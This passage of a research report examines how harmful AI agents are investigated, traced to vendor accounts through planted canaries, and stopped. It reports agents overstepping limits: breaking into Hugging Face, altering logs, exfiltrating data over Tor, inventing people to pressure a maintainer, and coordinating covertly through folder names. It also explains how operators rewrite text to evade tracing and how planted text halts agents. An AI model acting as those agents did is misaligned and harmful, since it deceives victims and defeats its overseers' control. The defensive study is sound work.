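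An examiner who finds no scheduled job therefore can't conclude that nobody asked for a reminder. Rerunning the agent shows only what it might have done. If the request to keep on top of unpaid invoices led to legal threats in 3 reruns out of 100, the owner's story would be possible, but he could still have ordered the threats in a message he later deleted.

Even a fair rerun is hard to arrange, because OpenClaw does not save the exact text that the model received at each step, and the vendor may have changed the model since. Agents may also recognise a test, as malware does. Aonzo and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether it was reading a test prompt or a real one, though this doesn't show that the model would act differently. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes a standard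 for agents' records that accordingly guarantees only what the system logged at the time, not that a rerun will match.

### Records kept out of the agent's reach

If reruns can't settle what happened, the original record has to be trustworthy. But as *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "the record is produced by the suspects". The harness writes the record, and the agent or its operator may be able to change it, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion tried to do.

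The usual remedy is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a hash of the one before, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain. This adds little overhead; *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. But the chain protects only what the harness writes, so a harness that leaves out actions or records false ones can still produce a valid chain.

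*Hearsay* (2026) tested this weakness. Zhao (2026) reports in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a hash chain over the harness's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a program that compared the harness's account with a log kept outside the harness caught all 28. The outside log recorded every request the harness sent to the model and every reply. The comparison was necessary, since readers who only received the outside log gave no better answers. The test was small and used planted errors, and even a perfect log of this kind shows only that the model said something, not that it was true.

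HANSARD is a design for keeping outside records on whole groups of agents. Independent recorders would note every call to a model, use of a tool, message between agents, change to memory and delegation of a task. They would number their entries, so a missing one would leave a gap, and publish hashes as they go. Anything that bypasses these five points would still go unrecorded.

Sardianos and colleagues worry most about "attribution laundering", in which a harmful act is spread over interchangeable agents so that none of them seems to have been necessary. Suppose three identical agents are ordered to leak a file. One sends it, and either of the others would have sent it if the first had failed. A test that removes one agent at a time clears all three, because the file would still have leaked each time.

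Their proposed measure compares the group with its members. An investigator replays the incident many times with some of the agents removed. If v(S) is the amount by which the chance of harm falls when the agents in S are missing, and A is the whole group, then

ρ = (v(A) − Σ v({a})) / v(A)

where the sum runs over the agents one at a time. In the example, each v({a}) is 0 and v(A) is 1, so ρ is 1, and the group did something that no member was needed for. If each agent had instead carried out one essential step, removing any of them would have prevented the leak and ρ would be (1 − 3)/1 = −2. To find the agent that actually sent the file, the investigator holds the other two to what they really did, which was nothing, and removes the sender. The leak then disappears.

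HANSARD also limits what an investigator may conclude from each kind of evidence.

| Tier | Evidence | What the investigator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story pieced together from the traces | Only a hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one outside recorder, with proof that nothing is missing | What the recorder observed |
| E2 | The same, plus replays | What caused the harm |
| E3 | The same, plus independent recorders in separate organisations | Which person or organisation was behind it |

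The agents' explanations of their own reasoning are not evidence of cause. Without sealed records from before the incident, the scale keeps every finding at E0, a hypothesis. This is too strict as a general rule, because it would apparently demote even the well-supported finding that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The scale makes more sense as a warning against naming someone as responsible from a single log.

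Nobody has tested HANSARD. Sardianos and colleagues call it "an architecture, not a system" and leave open what it would cost to run. They acknowledge that replays may be impossible with vendors' closed models, which can change without notice, and that ordinary backup agents would look like attempts at laundering. The *Hearsay* result supports keeping a record outside the harness, but it has no bearing on the replays or on ρ.

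An operator also has to install such recorders before anything goes wrong. A company that expects auditors might do so, but someone who wants to stay hidden will not. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log the operator controls still requires trust in the operator. If a hidden operator uses a hosted model, the vendor is the nearest thing to an outside recorder.

Everything Gruber and Hilgert catalogued is on the operator's machine, which the person the agent harmed usually can't access. A hosting company could give the police a copy of a rented server's disk, but the police would first have to identify the server.

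## Tracing an agent to its account by marking what it reads

Vendors are easier to find than an operator's rented server, since only a limited number of companies host capable models. But a vendor runs thousands of sessions at once and can't tell which one belongs to the agent a victim reports. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to identify the right session. Someone acting for the victim puts a distinctive marker, or canary, into text that the agent will read. The harness passes the text to the model, so the vendor can search its logs for the marker and find the account linked to it.

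### The four steps

Besides the operator, the agent, the vendor and the victim, the protocol involves an authority that acts for victims. This could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company. The authority has a standing arrangement with the vendor, so the vendor can check who is asking and log every request. Victims go to the authority rather than directly to the vendor, which limits the number of requests and makes it harder for strangers to use the search to unmask people.

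Suppose a retired teacher keeps getting emails about a debt she doesn't owe, always from throwaway addresses, and the police suspect an agent.

1. Inject. The police reply from her address, mention a made-up reference number such as 7QX-48213, and note the time.
2. Request. They send the number and a narrow time window to each vendor that might host the agent's model.
3. Search. Each vendor searches the text that went into its models during that window.
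4. Return. One vendor finds the number in a session, which gives it the account. It can warn or suspend the account holder itself, or give the police the account details if they have the legal power to demand them.

Nobody has to register the agent beforehand or give it an identity. The harness normally sends the model the exchange so far with every call, so the number should reappear in later calls. If the operator switches between vendors, as MJ Rathbun's did, the number could appear in several companies' logs.

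Chocron and colleagues note that the authority can sometimes use a passage the agent has already read instead of planting one, if the passage is long enough to be unique within the time window. The agents that attacked Hugging Face presumably read some distinctive internal text there. In principle, Hugging Face could have sent a few such passages to the main vendors on 13 July, a week before it learned whose agents they were. That would have worked only if OpenAI had searched its own internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

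Investigators create this indicator themselves, so they can make it unique. Malware analysts have to rely on whatever indicators an attacker leaves, such as the Chinese domain service that hundreds of attackers shared. Investigators still have to check for forgery, because an operator who notices the reference number could email it to somebody else's agent, which would put it in an innocent account's log. The rest of that session would usually reveal the forgery, because it would contain no emails to the teacher.

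### Exact strings and properties of the text

Chocron and colleagues call a marker like the reference number a lexical canary, which the vendor finds by exact matching. One random string is enough if the operator isn't trying to hide. In their tests on unaltered chats, exact matching flagged practically every marked session and almost no unmarked ones.

An operator who expects a search can have a program rewrite all incoming text before the model sees it. In the tests, paraphrasing destroyed many of the exact strings, even though the paraphraser had instructions to leave reference codes alone. An early version of the paper gives their survival rate as about 20% in one place and about 60% in another, so the size of the loss is unclear.

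The alternative is a semantic canary, a property of the text's meaning or style. For example, a message might be full of rhetorical questions, or a web page might read like a charity's site. The vendor looks for these properties with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise them. Ideally the agent needs the property to do its job. A scammer's agent has to respond to its target's mood, so a filter that hides the mood should also make the agent worse at scamming.

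A single property identifies nobody, because plenty of unrelated sessions have it too. The authority therefore draws k properties at random from a longer list, keeps the draw secret from the operator and works all of them into the text. A session counts as a match if the classifier finds at least m of the k. If each property turns up with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a match is

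P = Σ C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to k,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i properties out of k. In the invented example below, k is 5. The classifier finds each planted property 80% of the time, and reports any given property in 10% of unrelated sessions.

| Threshold m | Chance of matching the right session | Chance of matching an unrelated session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 41% |
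| 2 | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of the five removes most false matches and loses few true ones. But real properties tend to occur together. A page that looks like an online shop probably also has many navigation menus, so false matches will be more common than the formula predicts.

The secret draw also makes it hard for an operator to check whether a page is marked. In one set of tests, the authority drew seven properties from a list of 28 and required five of them for a match. The vendor, which knew the draw, wrongly matched 3.8% of unmarked sessions. An operator with the same classifier but no knowledge of the draw could only count how many of the 28 properties appeared. At the same threshold of five, it would have suspected 62.7% of those sessions.

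### Why watermarks and fingerprints fall short

Researchers had already developed two ways of identifying the model behind a text or a service. The first, watermarking, hides a pattern in what the model writes. In the best-known design, software divides the vocabulary into two lists before each word and nudges the model towards one of them. A detector then checks whether a text contains more words from the favoured lists than chance would explain. The second, fingerprinting, identifies a model from its responses to chosen inputs.

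*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) fingerprints agents by asking them to copy awkward strings exactly into a tool call. Models break text into tokens in different ways, so they make different copying mistakes, and the tool rejects the faulty calls. The first mistake often reveals the model's family. That mistake can't distinguish a small Llama-3 model from a large one, because both use the same token system, but the two differ in how they try to repair the call. With 50 strings, the method identified the right model out of six candidates 96.0% of the time, even though the five impostors had instructions to claim to be GPT-4o. With a single string, it was right 65.2% of the time. The tester has to see the agent's tool calls and the resulting error messages, which a victim usually can't.

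Chocron and colleagues argue that neither technique can identify an account, because both rely on a signal in the model's output and only the vendor's records link a session to an account. They are right about fingerprints, since a model has the same quirks for every customer. A fingerprint could still help the authority decide which vendor to ask.

They overstate the case against watermarks, because a vendor could give each account its own. *PersonaMark* (2024) hides a user's ID in the structure of sentences, and *Advancing Beyond Identification* (2023) embeds a longer message in the text so that a vendor can trace misuse to a particular user. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) works out how much text such tracing takes. With u users, of whom c may pool their outputs to confuse the trace, the number of blocks of text needed grows in proportion to

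c² · log²(c) · log(u) · λ,

where λ sets the level of security. Going from a thousand users to a million only doubles this, but going from two colluding accounts to four multiplies it by 16.

Per-account watermarks suit essays better than agents. The victim of a break-in may have only a few short commands to examine, and even the scheme for many users needs more text to trace a person than to show that a model wrote it. Zhao and colleagues add that watermarks interfere with tool calls, because a tool may reject a call with one wrong character. The vendor would also have to mark every customer's output in advance, whereas the authority can plant a canary after the trouble starts. A per-account watermark might have worked for an agent that wrote long public posts, as MJ Rathbun did, if nobody rewrote them.

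### Results in conversations, web pages and hacking exercises

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries in three settings. For conversations, an open-weight model, Qwen 2.5-7B, wrote 12-message chats and then rewrote some of the user's messages to include the chosen properties. The results cover 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations. For web agents, the researchers took 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and had GPT-4o-mini add the properties. For cyber agents, they built 15 practice websites with security flaws and had an agent running on Qwen 3.5-9B try to break in and find a hidden string. The web and cyber tests drew on the same list of 28 properties.

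With five markers and no attempt at evasion, the detection rates were almost identical, but the false-match rates differed. The last column applies each false-match rate to a vendor with 10,000 active sessions, a number assumed here for illustration.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched | False candidates among 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
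| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Cyber | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

A list of 1,060 accounts can't be treated as a finding. With five semantic markers, the protocol can at best produce a list for people to work through, and the researchers say they don't intend the protocol for automatic enforcement.

The cyber result is also less certain than it looks. It seems to rest on 28 sessions. If so, the classifier found 27 of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 99%. The false-match rate of 3.6% represents five or six of 150 unmarked sessions, and the true rate could easily be half or twice that. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the classifier's sensitivity after comparing results at several settings. They also discarded any marked page on which the classifier recognised none of the planted properties. An authority with a copy of the classifier could do the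 same before using a page, but without one it would get worse results.

There are plenty of conversations, but a model wrote them all from a fixed set of scenarios. Real users are more varied, which could make false matches more or less common. The marked and unmarked texts also weren't matched for length. If adding properties made the texts longer, the marked ones may have been easier to classify than they would be in a vendor's logs.

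Longer texts tend to contain more accidental matches. An early version of the paper compared 12-message chats with 40-message forum threads, using 20 markers in each. In the chats, a threshold of seven found nearly every marked session with about 1% false matches. In the threads, the threshold had to rise to about 13 to keep false matches that low, and detection fell to about 73%. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had transcripts of millions of tokens. Nobody has published a test of the protocol on sessions that long, and false matches would probably be far more common in them.

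### What rewriting does, and what it costs the operator

Detection in conversations fell from 96.4% to 19.2% when the incoming messages were rewritten by a model that knew the full list of properties but not which ones had been drawn. A plain paraphraser that didn't know the list reduced detection much less. An early version of the paper tested only a paraphraser on conversations and reported over 97% detection with 20 markers. The later results suggest that a determined operator could evade detection much more easily than the early version indicated.

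The authority can make up some of the loss by using more markers and requiring fewer matches. With nine markers against the informed rewriter, 92% of marked conversations were still detected at a threshold of two matches, compared with 47% at a threshold of four. But low thresholds produce false matches. Detection was more robust in the cyber sessions, where the informed rewriter reduced it from 100% to 84.4% with seven markers and a threshold of five.

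Chocron and colleagues argue that evasion has to cost the operator something, because a filter that removes more properties also removes more of what the agent needs. They calculate the odds for a filter that reliably removes r of the n properties on the list. The number X that happen to be among the k the authority drew follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(X = x) = C(k, x) · C(n − k, r − x) / C(n, r)

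The operator escapes if X is at least k − m + 1, because fewer than m markers are then left. In their example the authority draws 25 properties from 50 and requires 18, and the filter removes eight. All eight would have to be among the 25, which has a probability of about 0.2%. (Their approximation gives 0.38%.)

The same formula is much less reassuring for the cyber tests, where the authority drew seven properties from 28 and required five. A filter that removed a quarter of the list would escape detection about 22% of the time, and one that removed half would escape about 81% of the time. The protection then depends on how badly the filter damages the agent's work, which the formula doesn't cover.

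The evidence that filtering harms the agent's work is strongest for exact strings. When a filter searched for planted strings in the practice websites, the agent's successes fell from 23 of 45 runs to 4, yet many of the strings still got through. Strings inside web addresses survived most often, because changing them would have broken the links.

It is unclear how much rewriting text to remove semantic canaries harms the agent. With five markers, the agent solved about 21% of the exercises when nobody rewrote the pages, 18% when the paraphraser did and 25% when the informed rewriter did. These are six, five and seven successes in 28 sessions, so the differences are too small to be meaningful. Marking the pages may itself have hurt the agent, which solved 46% of the exercises on unmarked pages. With three markers, however, it solved 50%. In conversations, where rewriting worked best, the paper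 measures how much content is lost, but a scam could still work after losing a good deal of it. The claim that an operator can't escape without ruining the agent therefore has some support for exact strings and very little for semantic canaries.

*Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, a small follow-up study, tested how many markers to use. It covered 200 marked and 200 unmarked synthetic chats and replaced the trained classifier with keyword lists. After paraphrasing, a threshold of two found 47.5% of the marked chats when they contained two markers and 78.5% when they contained three. These figures are close to the 49% and 78% that the binomial formula gives if each marker independently has a 70% chance of surviving. The study confirms that a spare marker helps, but the formula accounts for most of the gain. There were no false matches at that threshold, though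 200 unmarked chats can't rule out a rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean 150 false candidates among 10,000 sessions. The paraphraser wasn't given the list of properties, so the study doesn't test the attack that did the most damage.

### Narrowing down the candidates

Chocron and colleagues report a false-match rate of 0.20% and a detection rate of about 79% with nine markers and a threshold of six. If 10,000 sessions are active during the time window, the vendor can expect about 20 false matches and has about a 79% chance of also matching the right session. Picking an account at random from the matches would be wrong about 96% of the time.

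The authority could then repeat the procedure with a new draw of markers. If the two rounds are independent, the chances multiply.

| Rule | Chance of finding the right account | Expected false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 79% | 20 |
| Match in both rounds | 0.79² ≈ 62% | 10,000 × 0.002² = 0.04 |
| Match in either round | 1 − 0.21² ≈ 96% | 40 |

Requiring both matches would put a wrong account on the list only about once in 25 searches, but the vendor would miss the right account 38% of the time instead of 21%. A vendor with a million active sessions would have 2,000 false candidates after the first round and about four after the second.

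The two rounds are probably not independent, because a session or account that matches by accident in the first is more likely than others to match in the second. A long session on a similar subject will tend to match again, and two draws from the same list will usually have some properties in common. If one in ten of the false candidates matched again, two would be left instead of 0.04. Multiplying the detection rates of the two rounds, which gives 62%, may also be wrong. If the 21% of cases missed in one round come mostly from operators who rewrite everything, the same operators will escape both times, and the detection rate for two matches will be closer to 79%.

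Another difficulty is that large customers would often match by accident. The agent may have started a new session by the second round, so the vendor has to compare accounts rather than sessions. If one company has 500 of the 10,000 active sessions, the chance that at least one of them matches by accident is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the chance that this happens in both rounds is about 40%. The vendor would have to read such customers' sessions to clear them.

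An exact string avoids nearly all of this, because a random code is very unlikely to appear elsewhere. The arithmetic matters mainly when the authority expects the operator to rewrite incoming text, and the 19.2% result shows that semantic canaries may fail then too.

### Getting the agent to read the marker

The protocol can't start until the agent reads something the authority controls. This is easy to arrange if the agent answers emails or runs a chat service. Otherwise, the authority has to guess where the agent will go next, leave markers there and set an alarm that records when the agent reads them. Chocron and colleagues distinguish agents that keep returning to the same place, agents that follow a foreseeable sequence, such as a list of a company's employees, and agents that only have a recognisable type of target. They say they did not properly test planting markers in advance.

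Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) argues that agents will take such bait at least as readily as human attackers because they pursue their objectives so persistently. The argument is plausible, but it is not a measurement, and it comes from a company that sells decoys. An unknown agent can also take a very long time to reach a decoy, as Reworr and Volkov found with theirs.

MJ Rathbun would have been one of the easier agents to reach, because it read and answered comments on GitHub. Somebody could have put a random code in a reply to it, and the vendor whose model it was using at the time should then have had the code in its logs. But the discussion was public, and once the story spread, other people's agents were probably reading it too, which would have put the same code in their sessions. Such matches are not classifier errors, so published false-match rates don't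 include them. A private message avoids the problem, as does a web page that gives each visitor a different code.

Markers can also disappear by accident, because many web agents strip a page down before the model sees it. Chocron and colleagues tested seven common ways of doing this. Codes in hidden parts of a page often vanished, while codes in the visible text nearly always survived ordinary clean-up software. When the agent used another language model to pick out the important content, each visible code still survived more than 60% of the time.

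### Vendors' cooperation and their customers' privacy

Chocron and colleagues timed searches for exact strings in up to 13,000 simulated sessions, but did not test the protocol with a working vendor. Searching the stored tokens was about twice as fast as searching the letters. Because the search covers only the time window, the computation it needs depends on how busy the vendor is during that window, not on the size of its archive. Searching for semantic canaries takes more work, because the vendor has to run a classifier over every active session or keep some of the model's internal calculations long enough to check them later.

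The protocol also assumes that vendors search honestly and don't warn the operator. Most probably would, but a vendor has little to gain from reporting a paying customer and even less from reporting itself, as OpenAI would have had to do in July. *Trace*, a proposed watermark for records of agents' actions, makes the opposite assumption about resellers, who pass on another company's agent under a false description and can edit the logs that would prove it. If the operator goes through a reseller, the account the vendor finds may lead only to the reseller, who then has to be willing to search its own records.

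Some sessions may leave nothing to search. The attacker in Zhuhai had limited how much OpenAI's Codex stored, and some vendors offer business customers contracts under which the vendor keeps no prompts. If a vendor keeps logs only for a limited time, a victim who complains after a month may be too late.

The search intrudes on everyone else who was using the model, because the vendor's software scans their sessions for signs of somebody else's crime. Searching for an exact string is fairly harmless, since the vendor learns nothing from a session without the string. A semantic search is more invasive. In the nine-marker example, staff would have to look through about 20 innocent customers' sessions for one suspect, whose session might not be among those they check.

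An authority could also abuse the search. The vendor sees a string and a time window, neither of which shows that an agent did any harm. A government could put a code in a document, wait for someone to leak it and ask vendors which account had an AI system summarise it. The same steps that identify a scammer would then identify a journalist. Chocron and colleagues recognise the risk of unmasking and surveillance, and want vendors to accept requests only from approved bodies, keep an audit record, limit the number of requests and review each one before naming anybody. Those safeguards would stop a stalker, but would work less well against a police force that is itself the approved body, unless the vendor demanded evidence of harm or a court order before it searched.

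Per-account watermarks require less searching, but they mark every user's text in advance. *Advancing Beyond Identification* acknowledges that users may dislike this, but says a vendor learns nothing unless the user publishes the text. This is less reassuring for people who publish anonymously, because the vendor could trace the text to their accounts.

### Agents that run without a vendor

Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose operators run an open-weight model on their own machines. They include open-weight models that a company hosts for others, such as those on OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, because the customer still needs an account. The method cannot trace an operator who rents a bare server and installs a model on it, because the hosting company, though it knows who pays, has no log of prompts to search.

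How much this matters depends on how many harmful agents run this way, which nobody knows. Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators prefer hosted models, because these are more capable and operators don't have to run them themselves. They cite the spying campaign run through Claude Code and the attacks on Mexican government bodies, which also used Claude. But Anthropic discovered the spying campaign in its own account records. If the group had run a model on its own hardware, there would have been no such records and perhaps no report, so known cases probably overstate the share of harmful agents that use hosted models.

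Some evidence also suggests that attackers can do without a vendor. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's forensic work. Thinkst considers it almost certain that real attacks will use models without safety restrictions, and the easiest way to get one is to download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions. A working tracing system would give careful operators another reason to use such a model. The operators who remained traceable would mostly be those who were careless or never meant any harm. Tracing them would still be useful, because an operator whose agent has gone wrong may welcome a warning.

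A marker can still help with a self-hosted agent if the police find the machine another way. If one of the agent's transcripts contains the reference number from the teacher's email next to the time the police sent it, they have good evidence that they have found the right machine.

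## Stopping an agent that is already running

Tracing an agent can take days or fail, and the agent may keep acting in the meantime. Stopping it often doesn't require tracing it first. Hugging Face, for example, locked its intruders out a week before anyone knew whose they were.

Unlike malware, which usually runs on its victims' computers, an agent usually runs on a machine that its operator owns or rents and reaches its victims over the internet. A victim of malware can therefore take it offline by pulling out the network cable, but a victim of an agent can only block it from their own systems. Stopping the agent altogether takes someone who controls one of its parts.

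| Who acts | What stops | Time needed | What can survive | Must the operator be known? | Malware counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The harness, its scheduled jobs and subagents | Seconds to hours | Whatever the agent left on other machines | Yes, if outsiders have to ask | Cleaning one's own computer |
| Vendor | Every call to the model from one account | Seconds | Programs already running, access to other models | No, only the account | Cutting malware off from its command server |
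| Hosting company | Everything on the rented machine | Minutes | Copies and backups elsewhere | No, only the machine | Shutting down a server |
| Issuer of a credential | Use of that password or key | Under a second to hours | Other credentials, data already taken | No | Changing passwords and ending logins |
| Site the agent acts on | Its account or address on that site | Seconds | Its activity everywhere else | No | Blocking an address at the firewall |
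| Domain registrar | Use of a domain name | Hours to days | Usually the agent itself | No | Sinkholing |
| Police | Servers in several countries, or the operator's freedom to restart | Weeks to months | Copies they did not find | Only for an arrest | The Emotet takedown |

The times are rough estimates, except for the fastest figure for credentials, which comes from a laboratory test. They start when someone decides to act, so they leave out much of the delay in real incidents.

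### An operator that acted quickly

An operator who knows what an agent is doing can stop it in seconds. Closing one conversation may not be enough, since subagents can carry on and a scheduled job can start the agent again, so the operator has to stop the whole harness and delete the jobs. This only works if the operator is paying attention and cares enough to act. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun let it run for six days after the attack on Shambaugh.

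In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to stop agents it was running itself. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the vendors' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff started reading the agents' records within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

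That is fast, but agents had been overstepping since 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and its general security monitoring caught them. Other operators have been much slower. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that one of three intrusions by Anthropic's models went undetected for months.

Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had left elsewhere. One had proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. An agent had also left messages on GitHub that offered to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts, which later agents did. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove this material and warn the users involved. The maintainer had already refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several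 cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert.

### How often AISI's agents overstepped

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over 10 of the 122 runs. The models differed a great deal.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
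| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

At the overall rate, an operator running 50 agents under the same conditions should expect about four of them to overstep. The rate measures how often agents crossed limits that nobody had enforced. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that AISI also had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. The rate is a poor guide to how often a technical barrier fails, since no agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox.

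In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. The ten runs weren't fully independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. AISI also doesn't know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. The account is AISI's own, and although AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident, the two had not yet agreed on what the review would cover.

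### Cutting off the server or the model

Defenders often stop malware by taking down the server that sends it commands. The malware then follows whatever fallback its author wrote, which researchers can work out from the code, as they did with the domain names Conficker would contact.

An agent that loses a server can look for another way to do the same job. OpenAI's agents had no official way to talk to each other, so they wrote messages as folder names in a package store. AISI's agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, and when someone challenged its code in public, it considered adopting a new identity. Nobody could have calculated these choices in advance. Many agents also have no command server to seize, because the harness already holds the task.

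An agent can only come up with a new plan by calling its model. If the vendor refuses the call, the harness receives an error message and can only retry or follow a fixed rule, such as switching to a second model. The cut-off also affects every subagent and scheduled job that uses the same account, on any machine. Most malware doesn't have this weakness because its instructions are in the file, but malware that calls a language model, such as PromptSteal, does.

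The argument rests on how agents are built rather than on experiments, and it has exceptions. A script that the agent has already started, such as one that copies a database, will keep running without the model. MJ Rathbun's operator used models from several vendors, so one vendor's refusal might have stopped the agent only until the next switch to another vendor's model. PromptSteal's samples together contained hundreds of keys. If a vendor cuts off linked accounts one at a time, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, the agent or its operator may use the remaining accounts to arrange a replacement, so it is probably better to cut them all off at once.

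Suspending an account can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a thief is using a stolen account, the owner loses service too, though suspension is usually still justified. If one company runs thousands of useful agents under a single account, the vendor would do better to cancel only the key that the harmful agent uses.

### Machines, credentials and accounts

A hosting company that switches off a machine stops the harness and any scripts that would have kept running after a model vendor refused service. It can also copy the disk first to preserve the transcripts. But the victim has to find the right company, and the address in the victim's logs may belong to Tor or to a hijacked server. The operator can also easily restart the agent elsewhere. Emotet's operators took about ten months to rebuild their botnet, but an operator with a backup of an agent's folder could presumably have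 it running on another rented machine the same day.

Of the methods used against malware, cancelling credentials needs the least change to work on AI agents, because a service refuses an invalid key regardless of who presents it. Software can also do it very quickly. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a mock service that stored records and gave an attacking program a valid key to it. When the program logged in to a decoy server, the alert made the service block that program. Its key stopped working within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. An earlier version took at most 266 milliseconds. Each figure is a single measurement on a small test system, so the results show what is technically possible but are weak evidence of what would happen at a real company.

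In a test with several agents, Ghifiardi planted a fake key where a real one had previously leaked. Three agents used it, and the service cut each of them off 39 to 59 seconds after giving it the key. The service then refused their 58 later requests, while the agents that had not touched the key kept their access. Cutting off agents individually protects innocent users, but stopping the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face this way would have required catching each one separately.

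In another of these tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but tried the planted one anyway and lost its access. Decoys work against human intruders because honest users have no reason to touch them. Because legitimate agents sometimes try them needlessly, Ghifiardi recommends temporary blocks, which lasted 15 minutes in the tests.

Ghifiardi also measured whether blocking prevented theft. An agent exported the records in all 20 runs in which the service leaked its real key, and in none of the 20 runs after Ghifiardi closed the leak. In 20 more runs, Ghifiardi also put a planted key where the real one had been. This led to 19 blocks, and the agent again failed every time, so blocking added no measurable protection beyond closing the leak. The tests used small models that run on a single computer, and stronger agents might have found another way in.

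A site can immediately suspend the agent's account or block its address. This stops the agent only on that site, and it may return under another name. Hugging Face had blocked some of OpenAI's agents before the main attack.

Registrars have less influence over agents than over botnets. An agent mostly makes outgoing connections, so suspending a domain might take down its website or control panel while the agent keeps running. Police can seize servers in several countries and arrest the operator. Arrest is the only measure that removes the person who might restart the agent, but the agent keeps running if its rented server stays on and the credit card stays valid.

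### Text that tells an agent to stop

A site can also try to stop an agent by planting instructions in the text the agent reads. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that instructions hidden in the replies of decoy services were more than 95% effective against automated attacks. Some instructions kept the agent busy with pointless work, and others got it to give the defender access to its operator's machine. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and developers increasingly build newer models and harnesses to resist planted instructions, as *Say Shibboleth* notes.

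Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested newer models with 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal details from a website. They put a stopping text into the second page that each agent visited. Some agents refuse a harmful request before they get that far, so the main measure leaves those runs out:

halt rate = H / (1 − R)

Here H is the share of all runs in which the agent stopped as soon as it read the text, and R is the share in which it had already refused. If the agent refuses on its own in 20% of runs and stops at the text in another 40%, the halt rate is 0.4/0.8, or 50%. Lee and colleagues also gave one of the models, GPT-5.2, 250 harmless tasks on pages with the same texts. Without the texts, it completed 78.7% of the tasks.

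| Planted text | Mean halt rate | Harmless tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Argument that the task is illegitimate, refined by an automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice citing computer-crime laws | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| String of characters optimised against a different model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Success rates varied widely. The best result was 98.1%, for one method against one version of Grok-4.3. Averaged over all four methods, the rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. When the operator's standing instructions were to ignore planted text, the rates for the two best methods fell to 16.4% and 7.7%. Planted text is therefore more promising against agents whose operators never expected it, such as abandoned or badly supervised agents, than against those run by a determined attacker.

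All these rates assume that the agent reads the text, so real rates would be lower. A stopped agent has also only given up its current task. The harness remains, and a scheduled job could start the agent again an hour later. WannaCry's kill switch, by comparison, worked on every copy that could reach the domain and had no effect on legitimate programs. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads, to spare harmless agents. A shop might still lose customers who send agents to buy things, because the text would stop those agents at the checkout.

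Other defences try to divert the agent rather than halt it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes one, called Cloak, Honey, Trap, that uses misleading text to waste an agent's budget and make it report false findings to its operator. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a defence that sends an attacking agent a series of false replies. Across eight publicly available hacking agents, it reduced the attack success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%. In 18.8% of runs, it also captured the key that the agent used to call its model. The model's vendor could use that key to find and suspend the account, although the attacker might have stolen the key. A defender who takes it may also be breaking the law.

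*Perry* (2025) reports that decoys reduced data theft by an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2 of 10 trials to none of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The more informative result is that about 90% of the agent's commands went to decoys, which at least gives defenders time to take other measures.

### Agents that could outlast a shutdown

If copies of an agent share one vendor account, the vendor stops them all by closing it. To survive that, an agent would need a model that no vendor controls, machines to run it on, money to pay for them and a way to keep its copies going. It wouldn't have to steal the model, because it could use an open-weight one.

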